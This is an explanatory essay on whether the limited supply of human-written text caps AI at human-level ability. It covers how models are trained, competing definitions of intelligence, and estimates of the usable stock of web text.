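# Does finite training data limit AI to human-level performance?

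## The argument that human data sets a ceiling

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. The supply of this text is limited. Some observers conclude that AI must level off near human ability, because a machine that learns from people will have nobody left to learn from once it has caught up with them. The dispute over this conclusion bears on forecasts of how far and how fast AI will advance. It mixes the question of how much data exists with the question of what a learner can get out of data of a given quality.

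### How developers make a language model

A language model works with tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Its training begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict each token in a very large body of mostly human-made text from the tokens before it. Models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of course slides, and developers gather and filter ten to twenty times more data than they use.

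The prediction task has a definite mathematical target, and much of the intuition behind a ceiling comes from it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the human author actually wrote. Suppose that a question comes up many times in the training text, and that 70% of the authors answer it correctly while 30% make the same mistake. A model that puts 0.7 on the right answer and 0.3 on the mistake has an average loss of about 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that is surer of the truth, with 0.95 on the right answer and 0.05 on the mistake, scores worse, at about 0.93. So pre-training rewards a faithful copy of what people write, errors included. (What a user can get out of such a copy, for instance by always taking its likeliest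 answer, is a separate matter.)

This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. The RLHF Book's slides show how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, much as a list in a document might.

Developers then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the RLHF Book describes it, developers start with a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. The score can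 also come from an automatic check that needs no human judgement, such as a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of a game. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* likens the environments for this kind of training to video games, where the model takes actions, wins points according to the outcome, and can make potentially billions of attempts.

A trained model can also use more computation when it answers a question, either by writing out intermediate reasoning first or by producing several answers and comparing them. Neither method adds new human text.

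How well any of this works on a given problem depends on the model's training distribution, the range of inputs it trained on and how often each kind occurred. An input is in-distribution if it is like the training examples in the respects that matter for the task, and out-of-distribution if it is not. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that has seen forks with three tines and forks with five, and is then shown one with four. The exact number of tines doesn't matter for recognising forks, so the new fork counts as in-distribution, though a network that had learned to rely on the tine count could still get it wrong. Go is out-of-distribution for a network trained on chess, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that such a network plays Go badly. Generalisation is correct performance on inputs that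 were not in the training data, and it gets harder the more those inputs differ from the training examples.

### The premises, and what would test them

The argument for a ceiling has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human-made data is finite. The test is a count: how much usable text exists, and how much does a model lose when it runs short?
2. A model learns only what its data contains. Two things could refute this: skill that a model gains by practising against an automatic check, and correct answers to problems unlike any it trained on.
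3. The data contains at most human ability. Here one has to ask whether a model that learns from many people can outscore the best of them.
4. So a model's ability levels off near the human level. Whether this follows turns on what "human level" and "intelligence" mean.

This argument does not depend on the data being finite. If a model learns only what its data contains, and the data contains at most human ability, then the ceiling would be the same even with an endless supply of human text. Finite data alone implies only that the gains from adding more will stop at some point, which could be well below or well above human level.

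The journalist Timothy B. Lee distinguished a shortage of data from a limit set by what the data contains in a late 2023 Understanding AI article, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after twenty textbooks. Another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they would contain very little she didn't already know. Lee suspects that AI performance will plateau around human level on many tasks for the same reason, and says the cause would not be a lack of data. He thinks better learning methods could make the apparent shortage of text "prove illusory", but that the plateau would remain.

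But Lee's student does not stop at the twentieth book. She goes on to research, where she learns more slowly by trying to make discoveries. She is then learning from something other than books, and a defender of the ceiling has to explain why a machine could not do the same. Lee answers that learning from the real world is slow. Chess has simple, fixed rules, so a program can work out the consequences of a move inside the computer, and chess programs have surpassed people. He gives the program Stockfish a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2839. (Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen could expect under 2% of the points in a match.) Thomas Edison, by contrast, had to experiment with 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Lee thinks most important work is more like Edison's search than like chess. That is a reason to expect slow progress beyond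 the human frontier in many fields, which is a weaker claim than a ceiling.

The argument also uses the word "data" in two senses. If it means human-made text, it is at least plausible that the data contains no more than human ability, but models don't learn only from that text, since reinforcement learning also trains them on their own scored attempts. If "data" includes those attempts, models do learn only from data, but the data isn't limited to human ability. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, according to Transformer. If "data" keeps one meaning throughout, the argument applies only to models that do nothing but imitate people, and the leading systems stopped fitting that description some time ago.

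### Human level, by whose measure

"Human level" can mean the level of the median person, the best individual expert, or all experts together, and whether a system reaches it depends on which is meant. A reader's comment under the Understanding AI essay mentions AlphaStar, a neural network that plays the video game StarCraft better than almost all humans. That puts AlphaStar well above the median person but still below the best expert.

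Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, applies a collective standard to AI research. It defines "AI-human parity" as the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. A system could reach parity through speed, numbers and breadth of knowledge even if each copy still learned new skills far less efficiently than a person does, and Forethought expects something like this to happen. Such a system would match the company's whole research staff but do worse than any individual researcher on tasks that require learning from a few examples.

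If human text does limit a model's performance, the limit is what all the people who wrote it know between them, so the model could still be superhuman in many ways compared with any one person. No one is a leading surgeon, tax lawyer and number theorist at once. A model that only equalled the best human work in each field would have a wider range of expertise than any living person, and it could combine findings that no one reader has held in mind together.

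### Who has argued for a limit

The best-known statement about finite data comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist. He made it in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, while accepting a prize for a 2014 paper on sequence-to-sequence learning (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, 2024). Dastin (2024) reported the talk for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Sutskever said that pre-training as people know it "will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing and data does not: "we have but one internet". The transcription in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* also includes the comparison that made the talk famous, "data is the fossil fuel of AI". A press report reposted by Low (2024) describes a slide with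 the same phrase.

The talk does not support a ceiling at human level, though people often cite it as if it did. Sutskever asserted the first premise but rejected the conclusion. According to Dastin, he suggested ways round the shortage, including models that generate new data and models that weigh several answers before settling on one, and he predicted superintelligent machines. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* summarises a later interview in which he complained that models do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at basic tasks, and that people learn far more efficiently. That complaint is about how models use data, and a second internet's worth of data would not resolve it.

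David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, similarly believe that imitation has a ceiling but AI does not. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes them as writing that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge that models extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". They propose learning from experience as the path to "superhuman intelligence".

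Lee comes closest to making the full argument, but even he thinks it entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. He was also writing when most progress came from pre-training on ever more text. According to Forethought, the shortage of good internet text held progress back in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up.

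Researchers such as Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, argue against any lasting limit. Davidson expects AI to learn about as efficiently as humans soon after AI systems start doing the research themselves.

### Three kinds of shortage, and a more careful argument

"Running out of data" can mean different things, which Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, divides into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as more Wikipedia articles. When the shortage is of quality, the developer has data on the right skill but wants better demonstrations of it, such as step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems that experts have selected, instead of whatever was on the web. Coverage is lacking when knowledge or skills are missing from the data altogether. For example, training data may include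 thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how one is built, and it may include nothing about how to run the machines in a particular factory.

Sutskever's point that there is only one internet is mainly about the quantity of data, whereas the ceiling argument is about its quality. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts or from things experts built. Up to that level, a developer can improve its data by filtering out poor material and paying better teachers. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Beyond that level, humans can't supply better examples, so AI systems have to construct them, which takes considerable computing power. Forethought expects progress to slow once at that point but not stop, because it thinks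 setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That reasoning holds well for mathematics and programming, but much less well for work whose results are hard to check, such as running a company for twenty years.

Sceptics can make a more careful argument from the coverage of human data than from its volume. They can argue that the volume of data does not prevent superhuman performance on tasks the data represents well, but that gaps in the data may limit AI's ability to solve new kinds of problem. This argument does not place the limit at human level. A sceptic can accept that AI could be superhuman at chess and mathematics, and still predict that it will struggle with problems unlike anything in the training distribution.

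Several observations support this argument. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from a given amount of data. He thinks developers have mostly "widened and improved the data distribution", so that it covers more of the world's tasks. If he is right, much of the apparent growth in models' intelligence comes from this wider coverage. Forethought, which is on the other side of the larger dispute, agrees that generalisation from reinforcement learning "still seems to be fairly limited", and that developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research one by one.

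Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, takes this argument furthest. In the subtitle of *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), he states that automating research and development "is not sufficient for superintelligence", and he explained part of his reasoning to Transformer. He argues that much of what skilled people know exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has run yet, so no gain in learning efficiency can extract it from existing records. For example, even if every employee at the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, and that their first attempt to use them would fail. He is arguing for delay more than impossibility, since he assumes people could produce the data.

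Davidson's side replies by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go poorly, but the same learning algorithm masters Go when trained on that game from scratch. Human learning shows how efficient such an algorithm can be. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, with a tiny fraction of the data Waymo needed for its driverless cars. If AI researchers find an algorithm that efficient, an AI could make up for gaps in its training data with a short period of practice in each new field. Otherwise, it will need a large stock of examples for every field, and no such stock exists for problems outside existing fields.

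## What "intelligence" means, and how the argument changes with it

Part of the disagreement over a ceiling is about which abilities count as intelligence. A sceptic who grants that AI may play superhuman chess, but expects it to struggle with a new kind of problem, is treating intelligence as the ability to learn. Someone who cites superhuman chess as proof that there is no ceiling is treating it as achievement. Suppose system A reaches a chess rating of 2,800 after ten million games, and system B reaches 2,000 after a hundred. By the standard rating formula, A would take about 99% of the points in a match between them. Two people can accept all of this and still disagree about which system is more intelligent.

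### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what definitions by psychologists and AI researchers had in common, and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, and at each step it gives the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins have a strong bias, an agent that keeps count can notice this and earn more reward by changing its guess.

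They then turned the summary into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
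- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from the first step onwards.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, which they call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

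An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect score in one 10-bit environment therefore counts as much as perfect scores in 1,024 20-bit environments.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. They give simple environments most of the weight so that an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

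IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does very badly on this measure because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, for example, perfect play would add less than 10^−300 to the total. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner would outrank Deep Blue. Their learner keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. 90% of the time it takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it takes a random one. It would play chess very badly, but it would pick up simple regularities in many other environments.

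So we can infer almost nothing about the universal intelligence of A and B from their chess ratings, because we would also have to know how they do at everything else. Even within chess, the comparison depends on timing. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with another that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at step 640 and leads from there. Legg and Hutter let each environment fix its own schedule of rewards instead of choosing one time horizon for all of them. B would probably score higher in a chess environment that gives most of its reward for the first hundred games, and A would score higher in one that gives most of its reward for games after the ten-millionth, unless B had caught up by then.

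This measure partly accounts for how quickly an agent learns, though people often describe it as a pure measure of achievement. Legg and Hutter write that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and under their formula slow learners lose reward while they learn. But the formula makes no deduction for what an agent learned before scoring began. If scoring starts after A's ten million games, A is treated as an agent that plays at 2,800 from its first move. The same applies to a language model scored after training on trillions of tokens.

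### Learning new tasks from little experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, made that deduction the centre of his definition. He complained that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

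Like Davidson, Chollet distinguishes between a learning algorithm and the network it trains. He calls the learning algorithm the "intelligent system" and what it produces for a given task, such as a finished chess network, a "skill program". The evaluation runs the skill program on new situations without the intelligent system.

Chollet measures the other quantities as information, relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are how much of that program the system already has before training. Experience is how much relevant new information the training supplies. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the program would still be missing from the best solution to the training situations alone. In outline, each task contributes

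skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and he averages this over possible courses of training and over tasks, with weights for how much the evaluator values each task.

B looks far better than A on this definition. It gained 20 rating points per game against A's 0.00028, a ratio of about 70,000. The ratio is crude, because ratings have no natural zero and late games teach less than early ones. Chollet recommends comparing systems with similar priors and similar experience, so we need A's rating after its own first hundred games, which the example doesn't give. The verdict could also change if B's developers had given it a grandmaster's opening repertoire and rules for judging positions, because its rating after a hundred games would then be weak evidence of its intelligence.

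The required level of skill matters too. Chollet sets a threshold for each task, above which a system counts as having solved it. At a threshold of 2,000, B has solved chess with a hundred games. At 2,500, only A has solved it, and the example doesn't show that B ever would. A fast learner can stop improving early, so efficient learning doesn't guarantee a high final level.

Chollet also explains why chess skill impresses us in people but perhaps shouldn't in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using general abilities that would also serve for many other tasks. A machine can reach the same skill using a method that is useless for anything else. Some critics complain that sceptics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a computer can do it. Chollet replies that these critics are confusing the intelligence researchers used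 to write the chess program with the program itself. In his view, no single task could demonstrate intelligence in a machine unless that task were to learn many new tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Stored knowledge and thinking on the spot

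Psychologists draw a related distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence, which Legg and Hutter credit to Cattell. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and practised skill a person has built up. Fluid intelligence is the ability to work out an unfamiliar problem on the spot. An adolescent may equal an adult in fluid intelligence while knowing much less.

In an AI system, we can distinguish crystallised from fluid intelligence by how much computation the system uses. Crystallised intelligence is how well it does with very little computation, such as one quick pass through a trained network, and fluid intelligence is how much better it does with all the computation it has. Chess ratings provide a direct measure of this difference. If a system plays at 2,800 when it can search through possible continuations, but at 2,300 when it must move at once, then 500 of its points come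 from working things out.

Chollet uses "fluid" differently, to mean the ability to acquire new skills. A system can have this ability without being good at thinking on the spot, and vice versa. B might learn very fast and still move instantly, with no search, while A might search deeply in every game and learn almost nothing. For the ceiling argument, the distinction between stored knowledge and thinking on the spot matters because human text mostly supplies stored knowledge. A shortage of text limits that knowledge directly, whereas thinking on the spot depends more on the available computation and how the system uses it. The two do help each other. For example, a mathematician who knows the existing theorems will prove more new ones than an equally quick thinker who has to rederive everything.

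### Usefulness and speed of adaptation

Companies and forecasters often prefer an economic definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. A customer who wants a strong chess opponent will choose A and won't care how many games it needed to learn, but one with a new game, no simulator and a hundred recorded matches would rather have B. By this standard, the value of learning efficiently depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get experience.

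Both definitions appear in a survey by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They sort definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do. They deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, since writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly hard, and that we overlook how narrow we are because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

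Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a proposed replacement for AGI. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. It is measured by how quickly the system learns new skills.

This definition and this metric give different results for A and B. Carlsen's rating is slightly above 2,800, so neither system has exceeded humans at chess, and neither yet meets the definition even for this one task. Which system is faster depends on the unit. B is much faster per game, but if A plays its ten million games in an afternoon inside a computer while B takes a month over its hundred, A is faster by the clock. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic limits on resources, but they do not specify the unit or how to decide which tasks are useful.

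Their criticisms of the rival definitions are uneven. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because, they argue, no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the theorem assumes a uniform average, as Chollet had already noted, and Legg and Hutter's weights are nowhere near uniform. A measuring scale also doesn't need a top score that any system can reach, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that no computer could run the agent with the highest possible score. The objection to OpenAI's definition is better, because checking whether a system meets it would require testing the system on an ever-growing list of jobs.

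### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of ranking systems by overall intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weigh all the possible goals and environments. Anyone can design a formula that gives a system a single score, but someone else can design an equally plausible one that gives a very different result. They make the same point about crystallised and fluid intelligence. On this view, if one system is better at chess and another learns chess from fewer games, there is no further fact about which is more intelligent.

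They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with odd mistakes even in its strong areas. A bizarre failure on one easy task therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. An excellent score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities either, because the correlation between IQ and other abilities was found in humans and may not hold for AI.

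Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows some overall comparisons. A system that did better than another at every goal in every environment would rank higher however those goals and environments were weighted. A machine that surpassed people at everything would therefore be superhuman in a clear sense, although they think that outcome much less likely than a mixture of strengths and gaps.

### A lookup table, AlphaZero and a human expert

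A table listing a perfect move for every possible chess position would be unbeatable, though there are far too many positions for anyone to build it. It would get the maximum score on a measure of chess achievement alone. Its universal intelligence would be about as low as Deep Blue's, because it covers only chess. But Legg and Hutter place no conditions on how an agent works inside, so a vastly larger table, with good actions for a huge range of simple environments, would score very well. Someone who finds that absurd probably thinks of intelligence as a way of arriving at behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself.

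Chollet does think of it that way, and his example is a more realistic table. It stores each training situation with a suitable response, and meets a new situation with the response to the most similar one stored. With unlimited training data it could master any video game, because the stored situations would eventually lie so close together that a near match was always available, but its ability to generalise would not have improved. Chollet suspected in 2019 that the neural networks of the time were conceptually similar to this table, but better at identifying similar situations.

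AlphaZero's trained chess network is specialized, much like Deep Blue, though the same learning algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. By any measure of achievement, AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that skill needs human data. It is much weaker evidence about learning from little experience, because it could play as many games against itself as it needed. Chollet observed in 2019 that, to his knowledge, neither AlphaZero nor its predecessor AlphaGo had found any application outside board games.

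Human experts also rely on knowledge from other people's writing, which is a problem for the view that such knowledge isn't real intelligence. A bridge engineer uses calculus, tables of material strengths and building codes that others worked out over centuries. By Legg and Hutter's measure and by the economic ones, she gets full credit for what she can do with them. By Chollet's, her schooling counts as experience, and it gave her much of the relevant information. She may still score well, since learning from a few pages what took others decades of trial and error is an efficient way to acquire a skill. But a sound bridge is weaker evidence of her own learning ability than it seems, because she would be a poor engineer without the knowledge she got from others.

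People often apply different standards when they compare humans with AI. They judge a person by what he or she achieves with civilisation's help, and a model by what it could do without such help. Either standard is defensible if they apply it to both.

### The ceiling argument under each definition

The conclusion that AI will level off near human ability changes meaning with each definition.

| Definition | A or B? | What limits AI |
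|---|---|---|
| Achievement across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Depends on their other abilities and on when scoring starts | Missing data, where a task is rare in the data and the system cannot practise it |
| Economic usefulness | A where practice is cheap, B where it is expensive | The same gaps, when filling them costs more than the work is worth |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | B, if their priors are similar | The learning method, not the stock of data |
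| Crystallised and fluid intelligence | Unknown without testing each with and without time to think | Text limits stored knowledge; computation and method limit thinking on the spot |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | B per game, possibly A per hour | Speed of learning, including speed of practice |
| Many abilities, no single scale (Chilson and Schwitzgebel) | No overall answer | Something different for each ability |

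If intelligence is measured by achievement, a gap in the training data matters only if the system has no other way to learn. A newly invented board game appears nowhere in human text, but a program that has the rules can learn by playing it millions of times. The sceptics' argument applies instead to tasks like running the machines in one particular factory, which may also be missing from the data and where a learner cannot make millions of mistakes.

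More data may make no difference on the learning measures. Suppose developers give A another ten million games and its rating rises to 2,850. A is now more skilled, but it learns no more efficiently than before. By the same reasoning, a language model could gain skill for years from a growing stock of text without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense. When the text ran out, its skill could stop rising without any change in its intelligence.

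However, wide experience may improve the learner as well as its skills. Someone who knows ten card games picks up an eleventh quickly. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) gives a theoretical result of this kind. When a model trains on n tasks instead of one, the guaranteed limit on the gap between its training error and its error on new cases shrinks by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would shrink it about tenfold. But the guarantee covers only tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the dispute is about tasks from outside it.

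The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that breadth has had this effect so far. In April 2026, it argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and the field supplies exact feedback on whether an answer is right. People, it said, can reason beyond what they know. The claim about models is testable, but the contrast with people looks too sharp, because the bridge engineer can't reason her way to a safe design without knowing a good deal about steel.

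### Objections to the measures

Legg and Hutter admit that their measure has a serious practical drawback. Nobody can compute it, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment and so calculate K(μ) in general. They say the measure is a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although no one can check for every kind. If the definition only required passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. An approximate test of intelligence could generate environments at random, score the agent in each and weight the results by program length.

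This is a good defence of the definition, but nobody has estimated human universal intelligence, so the ceiling argument has no human level to refer to. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how high a person would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, so they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below people.

The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. Changing the machine alters every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, but if that number is 100, the change can multiply a weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. One could design a machine on which chess has a one-bit description, and on that machine Deep Blue would easily outscore the simple table-building learner. Legg and Hutter recommend using only simple reference machines, and they expect the choice to make little difference when comparing highly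 intelligent agents, but they concede that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights. This objection matters here because the work people most want from AI takes place in complicated environments, which get almost no weight.

Chollet's definition requires measuring priors and experience, and its formal version relies on the same uncomputable description lengths. In practice, he chooses tasks for which everyone's relevant priors should be about equal. Developmental psychologists have proposed that humans have, from birth or soon after, a small set of priors called Core Knowledge: the assumptions that the world contains lasting objects and that some of them pursue goals, and an elementary sense of number and geometry. A test that requires only these priors should be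 fair to people and machines. To measure experience, the ARC Prize Foundation counts the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game before solving it and compares the count with a human baseline.

That makes the measure usable, but it involves some arbitrary choices. The foundation doesn't count reasoning steps inside the model, so a system that thinks for a week before each move scores the same as one that answers at once. It also starts counting at the first move, which leaves out the person's years of childhood and the trillions of tokens the model was trained on. The same doubt applies to B's hundred games, which are only the last part of its learning, and perhaps a small part.

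### Whether the dispute is only about words

Everyone can agree on the facts about A and B, so the dispute may seem to be only about the label "intelligence". Dhar and colleagues would drop the label because, they argue, intelligence has no stable definition and benchmarks meant to measure it predict poorly which models people prefer or which do well at practical tasks. They would instead measure generality, as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, along with how its success declines as tasks get harder.

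But someone still has to choose the distribution, which brings back the problem of weights. Their formula for generality also gives odd results, because it scores a model higher the more narrowly its successes cluster along the scale of difficulty. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another solves everything up to difficulty 10, and neither solves anything harder, the weaker model comes out about 32 times as general. The generality score therefore means little unless it is reported with how much each model gets right.

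Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the objection that the dispute is merely semantic by arguing that words matter a great deal when they set the goal of a whole field. They have a point, because a laboratory that wants systems like A will spend its money on simulators and training data, while one that wants systems like B will look for better learning algorithms. But this difference doesn't show that either laboratory has the correct definition, and Chollet explicitly says that his is not the only valid one.

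If both sides stopped using the word "intelligence" and spoke only of skill and learning speed, they would still disagree about how much valuable work resembles chess, where a system can practice quickly and often and the result is easy to check. If most of it does, systems like A could pass people in most fields, and their inefficiency would only make them more expensive to train. If the important problems are ones where each attempt takes months, or that come up only once, such systems will fall short on them, however high they score elsewhere. The two sides would also disagree about whether training on ever more tasks eventually produces a good learner or only a longer list of skills, and whether a system like A, with enough skill at AI research, could discover the learning algorithm that makes a system like B.

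## How much human text there is, and what a shortage costs

The first premise of the ceiling argument, that human-made data is finite, is the easiest to check with numbers. The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022) by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Their thorough 2024 revision puts the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Papers from May and June 2026 still cite this work for the limits of the supply.

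### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. From Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they estimate that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about 4 bytes per token, these central figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they let each figure vary over its plausible range, they get about 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

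They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is poor training material, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can train on the same text more than once and still learn from it, so they multiplied the stock by up to five. If 20% is usable and repetition triples its value, for example, 510 trillion becomes 102 trillion and then 306 trillion. On these figures, about two thirds of the 300 trillion comes from counting the same text more than once.

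Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using all of this private text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate privacy. Paying people to write more is even less promising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

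In the original 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. They attribute the later increase in the estimate to two findings about training. Carefully filtered web pages worked better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models also benefited from training on the same text more than once, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate could easily change again because it depends so much on training methods.

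The supply is also much tighter in some languages than others. Stan (2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*) reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content. If the same share applied to tokens, the 510 trillion would include less than 7 trillion in Chinese, before any filtering. A model can learn physics from English text and discuss it in Chinese, but it can't learn from English text what people have written about only in Chinese. Access is getting harder too. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), many rightholders have imposed technical barriers or legal conditions against AI training. The 300 trillion figure doesn't account for these restrictions.

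### When developers would use it all

Villalobos and colleagues found that training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that the largest ones in 2024 typically held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. They weighted this trend equally with a second projection based on how much computing power developers will have. The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

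The date depends on how developers divide computing power between a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and the amount of text used to train it. For a fixed amount of computation, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them on more text than this rule recommends. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so for the same amount of computation, overtraining by a factor of 100 means using ten times as much text and a tenth as many parameters. Overtraining by a factor of 5 brings the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100, to 2025.

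The 2025 date looks wrong for every developer that publishes reliable figures. In the table below, the counts for 2025 come from Epoch AI, and the counts for 2026 come from the developers' own reports: *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Year | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 30 trillion |
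| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 16 trillion |
| Solar Open | 2026 | 19.7 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

(Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, so the larger figure may be a mistake.)

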